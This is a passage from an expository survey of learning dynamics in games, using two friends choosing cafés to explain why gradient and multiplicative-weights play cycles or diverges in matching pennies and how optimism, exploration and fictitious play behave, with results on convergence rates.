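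Even when players do not count themselves, updating may reach a poor equilibrium. Four anticoordinators in a ring, at H, H, T and T, each have one neighbour in their own café and one in the other, so none of them gains by moving. If they alternated H, T, H, T, all four links would join different cafés instead of two. Finding the best split of a general network, which computer scientists call MaxCut, is also NP-hard. When all thresholds are ½, at least half of the links join different cafés at any equilibrium that updating reaches, because nobody shares a café with more than half of her neighbours.

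## Matching pennies with two actions

When a coordinator plays an anticoordinator, the game has no potential function to guarantee that play settles down. At every profile, exactly one of Ana and Ben wants to switch, so under best-response updating they cycle through the four profiles of matching pennies forever.

Taking turns stops two mismatched coordinators from swapping endlessly, but it does not help here. The friend who is satisfied stays put whether the two choose at the same time or take turns, so the loop is the same. Each friend spends half the rounds at each café and wins half the rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium, but anyone who noticed the pattern could beat either of them every time.

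Under the most familiar rules that adjust probabilities a little at a time, the loop does not settle down to both friends tossing fair coins.

### Circling under the replicator dynamic

Let x be the probability that Ana goes to the Harbour and y the probability that Ben does. The Harbour pays Ana 4y − 2 more than the Terrace, and it pays Ben 2 − 4x more. The replicator dynamic then becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot{y} = -y(1-y)(4x-2)$$

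Ana's probability rises while Ben is mostly at the Harbour, and Ben's falls while Ana is mostly there. Now consider the product x(1−x)y(1−y). The logarithm of x(1−x) changes at the rate

$$\frac{(1-2x)\,\dot{x}}{x(1-x)} = (1-2x)(4y-2) = -2(2x-1)(2y-1)$$

and the same calculation for y(1−y) gives +2(2x−1)(2y−1). The two rates cancel, so the product never changes. If both friends start at 0.75, it stays at 0.0352 for ever. Ana's probability is then ½ only when Ben's is about 0.17 or 0.83, and the pair can never reach (½, ½), where the product would be 0.0625.

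The orbit is a slightly squared-off circle, so its straight-line distance from the equilibrium varies a little, between 0.33 and 0.35. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, stays exactly constant. In this game it equals −½ log[16x(1−x)y(1−y)], which is 0.288 on this orbit.

Matching pennies is a special case of a theorem that Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved for all two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. In such games almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The argument is easiest to follow in log-odds, a = log(x/(1−x)) for Ana and b = log(y/(1−y)) for Ben. The replicator equations turn into

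$$\dot{a} = 4y-2, \qquad \dot{b} = 2-4x$$

Ana's speed depends only on Ben's position, and his only on hers. A small patch of starting points may therefore stretch and shear as it moves, but its area stays the same. If the equilibrium attracted everything near it, a patch around it would shrink to a point, so the equilibrium cannot do this. The constant product keeps the paths from escaping to infinity, and Poincaré's recurrence theorem then guarantees the returns.

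The result covers a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader, run in continuous time. Each player chooses the mixture that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. Different penalties give different rules, including the replicator dynamic, and the two players may use different ones. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that if no equilibrium uses every action, play drops the actions that no equilibrium uses and keeps moving among the rest, settling only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. The players' average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, faster than any discrete rule can guarantee against a hostile opponent, so even very low regret doesn't show that play is settling.

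### Discrete steps spiral outwards

Real learners move in steps, and steps make things worse. Write u = x − ½ and v = y − ½ for the distances of the two probabilities from equilibrium. Ana's expected payoff is 4uv and Ben's is −4uv. Dropping the 4, which only rescales the step, suppose each friend moves by η times the slope of his or her own payoff:

$$u' = u + \eta v, \qquad v' = v - \eta u$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms 2ηuv and −2ηuv cancel, which leaves

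$$u'^2 + v'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(u^2+v^2)$$

Each step follows the tangent to the current circle, so it ends outside that circle. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step, so the distance itself doubles in about 139 steps. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proves that on this kind of payoff, simultaneous gradient steps diverge from every starting point except the equilibrium. Shrinking the steps over time limits the outward movement but doesn't prevent it. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the friends still end up circling further out than they began.

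Alternation makes some difference here, unlike in the best-response loop. If Ben reacts to Ana's new position, so that v′ = v − ηu′, the quantity u² + v² + ηuv stays constant and the friends move around a fixed ellipse. They no longer drift outwards, but they don't approach the equilibrium either.

Multiplicative weights behaves like the gradient steps. Let a and b be the log-odds of x and y. One step adds η(4y − 2) to a and subtracts η(4x − 2) from b, and the KL divergence from equilibrium is log cosh(a/2) + log cosh(b/2). This function is strictly convex with its minimum at the equilibrium, and each step again follows the tangent to a contour line, so the divergence always increases. From (0.75, 0.75) with η = 0.1, one step raises it from 0.2877 to 0.2896.

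Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. This remains true if the players use different or decreasing step sizes, or play in a network of zero-sum games. Cheung (2018) reached the same conclusion for constant step sizes in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, and remarked that some researchers had expected the rule to behave like its continuous limit, the replicator dynamic. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, let players draw actions at random and learn from those, and the players' strategies still diverge from equilibrium.

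The area argument shows how much depends on the players' motives. One step of multiplicative weights multiplies the area of a small patch in log-odds by

$$1 + 16\eta^2\, x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

If both friends want to match, or both want to differ, the plus sign becomes a minus sign and the patch shrinks. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) uses this kind of volume calculation to compare learning in zero-sum and coordination games.

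### Averages converge, but machine learning needed more

Despite the outward spiral, the friends' average mixtures do approach (½, ½) if their average regret vanishes. In a zero-sum game their actual earnings add up to zero, so these cancel when one adds the two regrets:

$$\frac{\text{Reg}_A(N)+\text{Reg}_B(N)}{N} = \max_a\, u_A(a, \bar{y}) + \max_b\, u_B(\bar{x}, b)$$

The right-hand side is the total gap of the average mixtures, so we can prove that the averages converge by bounding the players' regret. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) builds on this identity. Multiplicative weights with a step size of about 1/√N therefore brings the averages within about 1/√N of equilibrium after N rounds. Fictitious play's averages also converge, although it has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent.

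Averaging is enough to compute the equilibrium of a small game. Machine learning researchers took up the problem because of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, one neural network generates samples, such as images, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real data. Training is a zero-sum game between the two, and it is notoriously unstable. Averaging the networks' weights over all of training is impractical, and the theorem that justifies averaging does not apply because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

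Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the difficulty to a toy case in which the generator only has to learn the mean of a distribution and the discriminator is a linear function. If the true mean is m, the generator's guess is θ and the discriminator's weight is w, the payoff is w(m − θ), which has the same form as the uv game. With a true mean of (3, 4), gradient training kept circling the right answer without reaching it. Common stabilising tricks, such as momentum or training the discriminator more often, narrowed the range of the cycling but did not stop it.

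### Optimism and extragradient

A plain gradient step fails because it responds to where the opponent is now, and by the time it takes effect the opponent has moved. The *extragradient* method corrects for this by looking ahead. Each friend makes a trial step, reads off the payoff slope at the trial point, and then takes the real step from the original position using that slope:

$$u' = u + \eta(v - \eta u), \qquad v' = v - \eta(u + \eta v)$$

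Unlike a plain step, this step also pulls each coordinate towards the centre by a fraction η² of its value. The pull lowers the squared distance to the centre by a fraction of about 2η², while movement along the tangent raises it by a fraction η². Each step multiplies the squared distance by exactly 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

*Optimism* gets nearly the same effect without the trial step. Each player uses the latest payoff slope twice and subtracts the one before:

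$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 2\eta v_t - \eta v_{t-1}, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - 2\eta u_t + \eta u_{t-1}$$

Since 2v_t − v_{t−1} equals v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1}), Ana in effect forecasts that Ben's next shift will be the same as his last. She still doesn't need to know his payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled.

Suppose Ana starts by going to the Harbour with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.5, so (u, v) = (0.4, 0), with η = 0.3. For the first step, each friend treats the previous round as identical to the starting round.

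| Step | Plain: u, v | Distance | Optimistic: u, v | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400, 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400, 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.400, −0.120 | 0.418 | 0.400, −0.120 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.364, −0.240 | 0.436 | 0.328, −0.240 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.292, −0.349 | 0.455 | 0.220, −0.317 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 0.187, −0.437 | 0.475 | 0.102, −0.350 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.056, −0.493 | 0.496 | −0.013, −0.346 | 0.346 |

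The plain and optimistic rules first differ at step 2. Ben has just moved from 0 to −0.12, and the optimistic Ana acts as if he were at −0.24, so she turns back towards the centre earlier. One more plain step would give Ben a negative probability of going to the Harbour. The optimistic pair's squared distance from the centre is soon multiplied by 0.9 at each step. For η up to ½, the long-run factor is (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, or about 1 − η² for small steps. If η is above about 0.58, the forecasts overshoot so much that the optimistic rule diverges too.

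Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the last iterate of the optimistic rule converges when the payoff is a product like uv and the strategies can be any numbers. When they trained GANs to generate DNA sequences, the optimistic versions came consistently closer to the true distribution than the gradient versions. In *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) proved that with an extragradient step the last iterate converges in a wider class of problems, including some non-convex ones. The distance to a solution also falls at every step. They proved that without the extra step, the method makes no progress on average towards a solution in games like matching pennies, whatever the schedule of step sizes.

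Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which complicates the proofs. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights, which applies the same correction to the payoffs in the exponent, converges when the step size is small and the equilibrium is unique. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends the result to smooth payoffs that are convex for one player and concave for the other. Popov had proved this for the gradient version in 1980. The multiplicative weights proof took longer because its steps become small near the boundary, wherever the solution is, while optimistic gradient steps become small only when play is near a solution.

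Optimism improves the averages too. With a constant step size, it keeps the players' total regret in a zero-sum game below a fixed bound however long they play. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove the same for an optimistic version of fictitious play in games where each player has two actions, provided the only equilibrium is fully mixed. By contrast, the regret of fictitious play with alternating moves in matching pennies grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

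All these rules assume that a player learns what each of her actions would have earned, but last-iterate convergence is still possible with less information. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) studies players who do not know the payoff table and see only their own payoff and the opponent's action. When each player has d actions, Zhang's algorithm reduces the total gap to about √(d/t) at every round t, and no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

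### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can be slow

Convergence in the limit says nothing about speed. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, constructed a lopsided matching pennies on which optimistic multiplicative weights can take as long as one likes. In the friends' terms, Ana receives the following payoffs and Ben loses the same amounts, with δ a small positive number:

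| | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | ½ + δ | 0 |
| **Ana: T** | ½ | 1 |

Ana is still the coordinator, but if Ben is at the Harbour she gains only δ by joining him. In equilibrium, Ben goes to the Harbour with probability 1/(1+δ) and Ana with probability 1/(2(1+δ)). For δ = 0.01, these probabilities are about 0.990 and 0.495.

Both friends start with fair coins. The Terrace is much better for Ana at first, so she shifts towards it, and Ben moves to the Harbour to avoid her. Once he is there more than 99% of the time, the Harbour becomes better for Ana, but by at most 0.01 a round, so she drifts back very slowly. Throughout this drift the Harbour remains better for Ben, and his log-odds in its favour keep growing. When Ana's probability of going to the Harbour finally passes 0.495, the Terrace becomes better for Ben, but he stays mostly at the Harbour until his log-odds have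 fallen back, which takes about as long as they took to build up. Meanwhile, Ana continues well past her equilibrium probability. After roughly 1/δ rounds the total gap is still above a fixed constant, and since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can hold.

Later loops are smaller, so play eventually converges. But when Cai and colleagues simulated the game with δ = 0.01, Ben's probability came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and they had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

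Optimistic gradient steps avoid this problem because they do not keep the whole record of past payoffs. Suppose that Ben has log-odds of 50 in favour of the Harbour when the Terrace becomes better by ½ per round. With η = 0.1, multiplicative weights lowers his log-odds by 0.05 a round, so he takes about 1,000 rounds to return to even chances. A gradient learner in the same position has a probability of exactly 1, and further evidence for the Harbour had no effect once he reached it. His probability starts falling immediately, by 0.025 a round, and reaches ½ after 20 rounds. On every game of a given size, the total gap of optimistic gradient play falls at least as fast as a constant over √T. A gradient rule that adds up all past payoffs before it computes the probabilities is as slow as multiplicative weights on this game, so the delay comes from keeping the whole record. Long memory also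 caused the exponential delays of fictitious play in potential games.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the slowness using the same bowl in log-odds that plain multiplicative weights climbs. Optimism makes play descend the bowl, and the paper proves that one step lowers the divergence from equilibrium by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the players' payoffs under their current mixtures. Ana's variance is x(1−x) times the squared difference between her two payoffs, where x is the probability that she goes to the Harbour. In ordinary matching pennies, the two friends' variances add up to 0.375 at (0.75, 0.75) but only 0.008 at (0.999, 0.999), even though the payoff differences are twice as large there. Play descends slowly far from the centre because the optimistic correction depends on curvature,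 and the sides of the bowl are nearly straight there.

The rule is therefore slow when play spends a long time near a corner, which happens when the equilibrium is close to one. If the smallest equilibrium probability is δ, Lazarsfeld and colleagues find that the time needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, and they give games that match this bound. The rule can also be slow when the actions' payoffs barely differ, even if the equilibrium is at the centre.

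If play starts from fair coins in any two-action game with a mixed equilibrium, the total gap is at most about 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, in at least one of the first T rounds. But for any T, there is a two-action game in which the probabilities stay far from equilibrium in all T rounds. The friends can therefore have little to gain by changing their strategies even when their probabilities are far from equilibrium.

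### Exploration and a game with two states

A player can also forget by deliberately keeping her options open. Suppose each friend pays a small penalty for moving away from a fair coin, so that Ana's slope becomes v − τu and Ben's −u − τv. A plain simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2$$

With η = 0.3 and τ = 0.2 this is 0.974, and the friends spiral inwards. With τ = 0.1 it is 1.031 and they still spiral outwards, so the penalty has to outweigh the outward drift that the step size causes. Reinforcement learning commonly uses an entropy bonus, which rewards a player for randomising and has a similar effect.

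However, an entropy bonus can move the point where play settles away from the equilibrium. This doesn't happen in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is already a fair coin. But if Ana values a meeting at the Harbour at 3, a bonus of strength 0.5 would shift the friends' probabilities of going there from ½ and ⅓ to about 0.57 and 0.36. They would have to reduce the bonus over time to reach the equilibrium.

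Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a version of matching pennies that changes in response to play. The game has two states. In state A the first player wins if the coins match, and in state B she wins if they differ, so the two players swap the roles of coordinator and anticoordinator. The state switches whenever the first player shows heads. Each player learns separate probabilities for the two states and weighs future rewards by a discount factor between 0 (only the present counts) and 1.

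Without exploration, players who care only about the present follow closed loops in each state, as under the replicator dynamic. As the discount factor rises, the paths become more tangled, and at 0.95 they are chaotic, so starting probabilities that differ by 0.001 lead to quite different paths. Geng and colleagues show that a weighted version of the area argument still holds, so no fully mixed equilibrium can attract the play around it. With an exploration strength of 0.1, the chaos disappears for every discount factor they tested. At 0.95, paths from ten randomly chosen starts all converged to playing each action with probability one half in both states.

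The equation behind this is short. Let z be a player's log-odds for one action over another and D the current difference between their long-run values. Then

$$\dot{z} = D - \tau z$$

Without exploration (τ = 0), z adds up all past differences with equal weight. With exploration, old differences fade over a time of about 1/τ, so a player keeps a strong preference for an action only if it continues to do better than the other. A mixed equilibrium attracts nearby play exactly if τ is larger than the fastest rate at which small deviations would grow without exploration. In ordinary matching pennies that rate is zero, because play circles the equilibrium, so any amount of exploration is enough in continuous time.

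### The feeble twin

Forgetting can also have a strange side effect. In *No-Regret Dynamics Do Not Eliminate Dominated Strategies* (2026), one player of a skewed matching pennies has an additional action, a "feeble twin" that is always slightly worse than one of her others. In the friends' terms, Ana can go to the Terrace on foot or take a taxi there, which costs her 0.2:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|
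| **Ana: H** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ana: T on foot** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Ana: T by taxi** | −0.2, 1 | 0.8, 0 |

Walking beats the taxi by 0.2 whatever Ben does, so the taxi is strictly dominated. Even so, a sensible learner may not give it up for good if both players use projected gradient steps, which move the probabilities along the payoffs and then replace the result with the nearest valid mixture.

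At one point in the cycle, Ana is at the Harbour with certainty and Ben is drifting to the Terrace to avoid her. When his probability of being there passes 5/6, the Terrace becomes better for her than the Harbour and she starts to walk there. Past 0.9, the taxi also has a higher payoff than the average of her other two actions, so it gains probability too, though less than walking. Ben responds by drifting back to the Harbour, Ana returns there too, and the probabilities of both ways of reaching the Terrace drop to zero. The next round then starts from the same place. The paper proves that play approaches this cycle from a non-negligible set of starting points, including when the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, so that neither player has any regret in the long run. William Sandholm and colleagues had found a similar cycle numerically in 2008, in rock-paper-scissors with a feeble twin.

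Under multiplicative weights the taxi would disappear, because its probability relative to walking is multiplied by e^(−0.2η) every round and never recovers. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that dominated actions die out under continuous-time rules that accumulate payoffs in this way, and they also die out under gradient rules that keep a running total and project only when choosing. The projected gradient learner loses the record each time she reaches the edge. When she chooses the Harbour with certainty, both ways of reaching the Terrace have probability zero, so her mixture doesn't show that the taxi has always been worse. Losing the record in this way also lets optimistic gradient play escape quickly from the lopsided game of Cai and colleagues.

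Players can have low regret and still play dominated actions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some congestion games, where players choose among shared resources that get worse with crowding, average regret can fall as fast as 1/T while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. The learning rules in that result were constructed for the proof. The feeble twin example is more troubling because it uses projected gradient, an ordinary learning rule.

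## Matching pennies with many actions, and the speed of fictitious play

Optimistic rules bring the players' current strategies to equilibrium, while fictitious play brings only their average strategies there. For more than seventy years mathematicians have studied how quickly those averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games, but they still have no complete answer. Much of the difficulty already appears in matching pennies with three actions.

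### Ten rounds with three cafés

Suppose a new café, the Garden (G), opens. Ana still wants to meet Ben and Ben still wants to avoid her, and Ben now pays Ana 1 when they meet and nothing when they do not. Ana's payoffs form the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T | Ben: G |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ana: T** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ana: G** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

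In the only equilibrium both friends visit each café with probability ⅓, and Ana earns ⅓ a round.

In a zero-sum game, researchers call the total gap the *duality gap*. For average mixtures x̄ (Ana's) and ȳ (Ben's) it is

$$\text{gap}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \max_a\, u_A(a, \bar{y}) - \min_b\, u_A(\bar{x}, b)$$

The first term is the most Ana could earn against Ben's record, and the second is the least Ben could lose against hers. With three cafés, the first term is the share of rounds Ben has spent at his most visited café, and the second is the share Ana has spent at her least visited one.

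Under fictitious play, Ana goes where Ben has been most often, and Ben goes where Ana has been least often. Both break ties in the order H, T, G. The cumulative gap below is the duality gap multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Ana's visits (H, T, G) | Ben's visits (H, T, G) | Cumulative gap | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
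| 2 | H | T | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | H | T | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | T | T | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | T | G | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | T | G | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | T | G | 3, 4, 0 | 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | T | G | 3, 5, 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | G | G | 3, 5, 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | G | G | 3, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 4 | 0.40 |

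The cumulative gap never falls, and it rises only in rounds 1, 3, 4 and 8, each the last round before one of the friends switches. When neither is about to switch, the two parts of the gap, Ben's highest count and Ana's lowest count, change by the same amount. Both rise by 1 if the friends are at the same café, and neither changes if they are apart. The same cancellation happens in every zero-sum game, because each such round adds the same payoff to both parts. The gap grows only when a player finds out one round late that their action is no longer the best.

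In the continuous best-response dynamic, players switch at the exact moment of indifference, so these delays do not occur. The cumulative gap then stays constant, so the duality gap falls in proportion to 1/t, as Christopher Harris showed in 1998. In discrete rounds, the speed of convergence depends on how often players switch and how much each late switch adds to the cumulative gap.

### Robinson's bound and Karlin's conjecture

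George Brown, who worked on fictitious play at the RAND Corporation, published it in 1951 as a way to compute the solution of a zero-sum game. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it drives the duality gap of the averages to zero in every zero-sum game, however the players break ties.

Her proof is by induction on the number of actions. If some action is never a best response during a long stretch of rounds, play proceeds as it would in a smaller game without that action, where convergence can already be assumed. If every action is a best response at some point in the stretch, no action's total payoff can end up behind the best total by more than an amount proportional to the stretch's length, because each round changes the totals by a bounded amount. That gap is small compared with a much longer history.

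The argument gives a slow guarantee. For a game with m actions for one player and n for the other, it bounds the duality gap by a constant times

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as many rounds. In a 1959 book, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game, which would mean only four times as many rounds. Simulations seemed to support this. No-regret rules such as multiplicative weights achieve this rate, but their proof does not carry over directly to fictitious play, which can have large regret against some opponents.

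### What ties can do

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture using the identity matrix. A player with several best responses may choose any of them, and they broke these ties in a way that keeps the gap large. With n actions per player, the gap then closes only at the rate t^(−1/n).

With two cafés, they break each tie in whichever way leaves the larger gap, and this gives t^(−1/2). With three, they repeatedly run the two-café game inside the larger one:

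| After round | Ana's visits (H, T, G) | Ben's visits (H, T, G) | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 10, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 15, 9 | 5 |

After round 3, Ana keeps going to the Garden, which Ben has visited most. Ben has a tie between the other two cafés and splits his visits so that all three of his counts are equal by round 6, which gives Ana a three-way tie. She stops going to the Garden, and Ben still avoids it because she has been there so often. The friends play the two-café game from scratch until her counts are equal again, then repeat the procedure with a different café left out.

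Each repetition lasts longer than the last, and the two-café game inside it adds an amount to the cumulative gap that grows with the square root of the repetition's length. After i repetitions the cumulative gap is of order i² and the number of rounds, t, is of order i³, so the duality gap is of order t^(−1/3). Running this three-café play inside a four-café game gives a duality gap of order t^(−1/4), and so on for more cafés.

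The trick works only if Ben splits his visits exactly and Ana ignores a café that is as good as the others, so the tie-breaking rule has to change as play proceeds. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguish the strong form of Karlin's conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking and which they disproved, from a weak form in which players break ties by a fixed order or at random. Their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking suggested a convergence rate of t^(−1/2).

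For the identity matrix, a fixed order does restore Karlin's rate. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves this for all games in which Ana earns a positive amount for a meeting, possibly different at each café, and nothing otherwise. Under a fixed order, play always alternates between two phases, both visible in the ten rounds above. The friends are at the same café until Ben leaves, and then they are apart until Ana follows him. In a longer run, these cycles of meeting and parting last 3, 5, 9, 11, 15, 17 and 21 rounds, 81 in all, while the cumulative gap reaches only 10.

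The proof shows that this pattern holds in general. Each cycle adds at most a constant to the cumulative gap and lasts at least about as many rounds as the size of that gap. If every cycle added 1, then after s cycles the cumulative gap would be s and about s²/2 rounds would have passed, so the duality gap after t rounds would be of order 1/√t. Fictitious play also converges no faster than this on the identity matrix.

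The two ways of breaking ties differ little early on. After 75 rounds with three cafés, the cumulative gap is 10 under Daskalakis and Pan's tie-breaking and 9 under the fixed order.

### Slow games without ties

Fixed tie-breaking does not guarantee Karlin's rate in general. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) built a game with ten actions per player in which the rate is t^(−1/3) and no tie occurs after the first round. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extended Karlin's rate to generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, under any tie-breaking rule, if both players start in the same way.

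Wang starts from ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same action always choose the same action. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After s runs, or t = s² rounds, the best action's total payoff is about ⅔s. The duality gap in a symmetric game is twice that total divided by t, which here is about 1.33/√t.

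The ten-action game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors. While the players are in one copy, its payoffs steadily raise the totals of the actions in the next copy and lower those in the third. When the next copy's totals overtake, play moves there. Wang used a computer search to choose the payoffs between copies so that, when play enters a copy, the totals of its three actions are the right distances apart to start a new, longer spiral. The k-th visit lasts about k² rounds and raises the highest total by about k. After K visits, the highest total is of order K² and the number of rounds is of order K³. Daskalakis and Pan obtained the same growth rates in their three-café play by choosing among ties, whereas Wang obtains them through the payoffs.

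The tenth action removes the ties. Both players choose it only in the first round, when there is no history and every action is equally good. Its payoffs give the other nine actions the starting totals that the cycle needs, plus offsets smaller than 1/900. Totals that are not tied differ by more than the offsets, so the offsets break every later tie without changing the order of untied totals. Since both players must start with this action, the theorem does not cover every way of starting the game.

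In Wang's simulation, the gap after t rounds is about 0.36 t^(−1/3), so it takes about 47 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.001, compared with about 1.8 million in rock-paper-scissors.

Convergence can be even slower. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed for every k ≥ 2 a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the duality gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). Again, both players open with a prescribed action and have a single best response in every later round. The construction uses 11 actions for t^(−1/3), 20 for t^(−1/4) and 31 for t^(−1/5), though they also found a seven-action game with the rate t^(−1/3). Because k can be arbitrarily large, no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 bounds the gap in all zero-sum games.

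They build each slower game by keeping the old game whole and adding 2k + 3 actions. Play follows a long stretch of the old game's path until one of the new actions becomes the best response and ends the stretch. The other new actions then restore the old game's relative totals at a higher level, so play can run through a similar stretch again. Each step needs only one copy of the old game. If it needed three, as in Wang's game, the number of actions would grow exponentially with k. The three researchers developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

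Robinson's bound still allows slower play than this. With n actions each, the exponent in the new games is about −1/√n, while hers is −1/(2n − 2), and nobody knows how close play without ties can come to her bound. There is also no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. All the slow examples are special constructions, and the conjecture remains open for games with random payoffs, where simulations show the faster rate.

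### Averages that never settle

Robinson proved that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If a game has many equilibria, this does not establish whether the averages approach any particular one.

Go back to two cafés, but let Ben also stay at home, which costs him ¼ whatever Ana does:

| | Ben: H | Ben: T | Ben: home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: H** | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| **Ana: T** | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

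If Ana goes to the Harbour with any probability between ¼ and ¾, Ben loses at least ¼ on average by going out, so he does no worse by staying at home. Every such probability is an equilibrium strategy for her. Ben's only equilibrium strategy is to stay at home.

Now suppose they use fictitious play, and Ana's share of visits to the Harbour has just risen above ¼. Ben stays at home. His absence adds ¼ to both of her totals, so it does not change which café looks better to her, and she keeps going to the Harbour. Her share rises through the whole range of equilibria and past ¾. Ben then starts going to the Terrace, and after a few of his visits Ana changes café too, and her share starts to fall. If t rounds have passed when her share is ¼, she needs 2t more visits to the Harbour to bring it to ¾, since (t/4 + 2t)/(3t) = ¾. Each swing therefore takes about twice as long as all the rounds before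 it, and the swings never die out.

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that this happens under every tie-breaking rule in a class of zero-sum games. In these games, once strictly dominated actions are removed, a player's equilibrium strategies fill a solid region, as Ana's interval does, and each of these strategies uses every remaining action. If the player starts outside the region, for instance with no history, her average cannot converge to any point in it.

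The argument just given for Ana covers points inside the region, but points on its edge need a different one. There the opponent sometimes leaves his equilibrium action, and these deviations can never give all her actions equal payoffs, because then they would form a second equilibrium strategy for him. One of her actions therefore falls behind by an amount proportional to the number of deviations so far, and it can catch up only through further deviations. If her average settled at a point, she would have to keep using every action at fairly regular intervals. The number of deviations would then have to grow faster than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

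Ana loses nothing in the limit by drifting, because every point in her region guarantees her the same ¼. But her average never stops moving, so she can't use that as a sign that she has finished learning. Moon's conditions are rather special, since a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range has a single equilibrium. They arise more easily when payoffs are round numbers.

### Choosing the step size

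Fictitious play moves the average towards the current best response by a step of 1/(t+1), whether or not a step of that size helps. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, choose the step η that makes the next duality gap smallest:

$$z_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,z_t + \eta_t\, b_t$$

Here z is the pair of mixtures and b is the pair of best responses. If a step of size η changes neither best response, it multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − η, so longer steps shrink the gap more.

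A fully greedy choice of step size can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, paper is the best response and the best step is ⅔, which leaves them at one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Paper and scissors are now tied as best responses. If the players pick paper again, any step further toward it makes things worse, so the best step is zero and play stops short of equilibrium. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require a step of at least a small δ, which carries play past the tie. They call the method almost greedy fictitious play.

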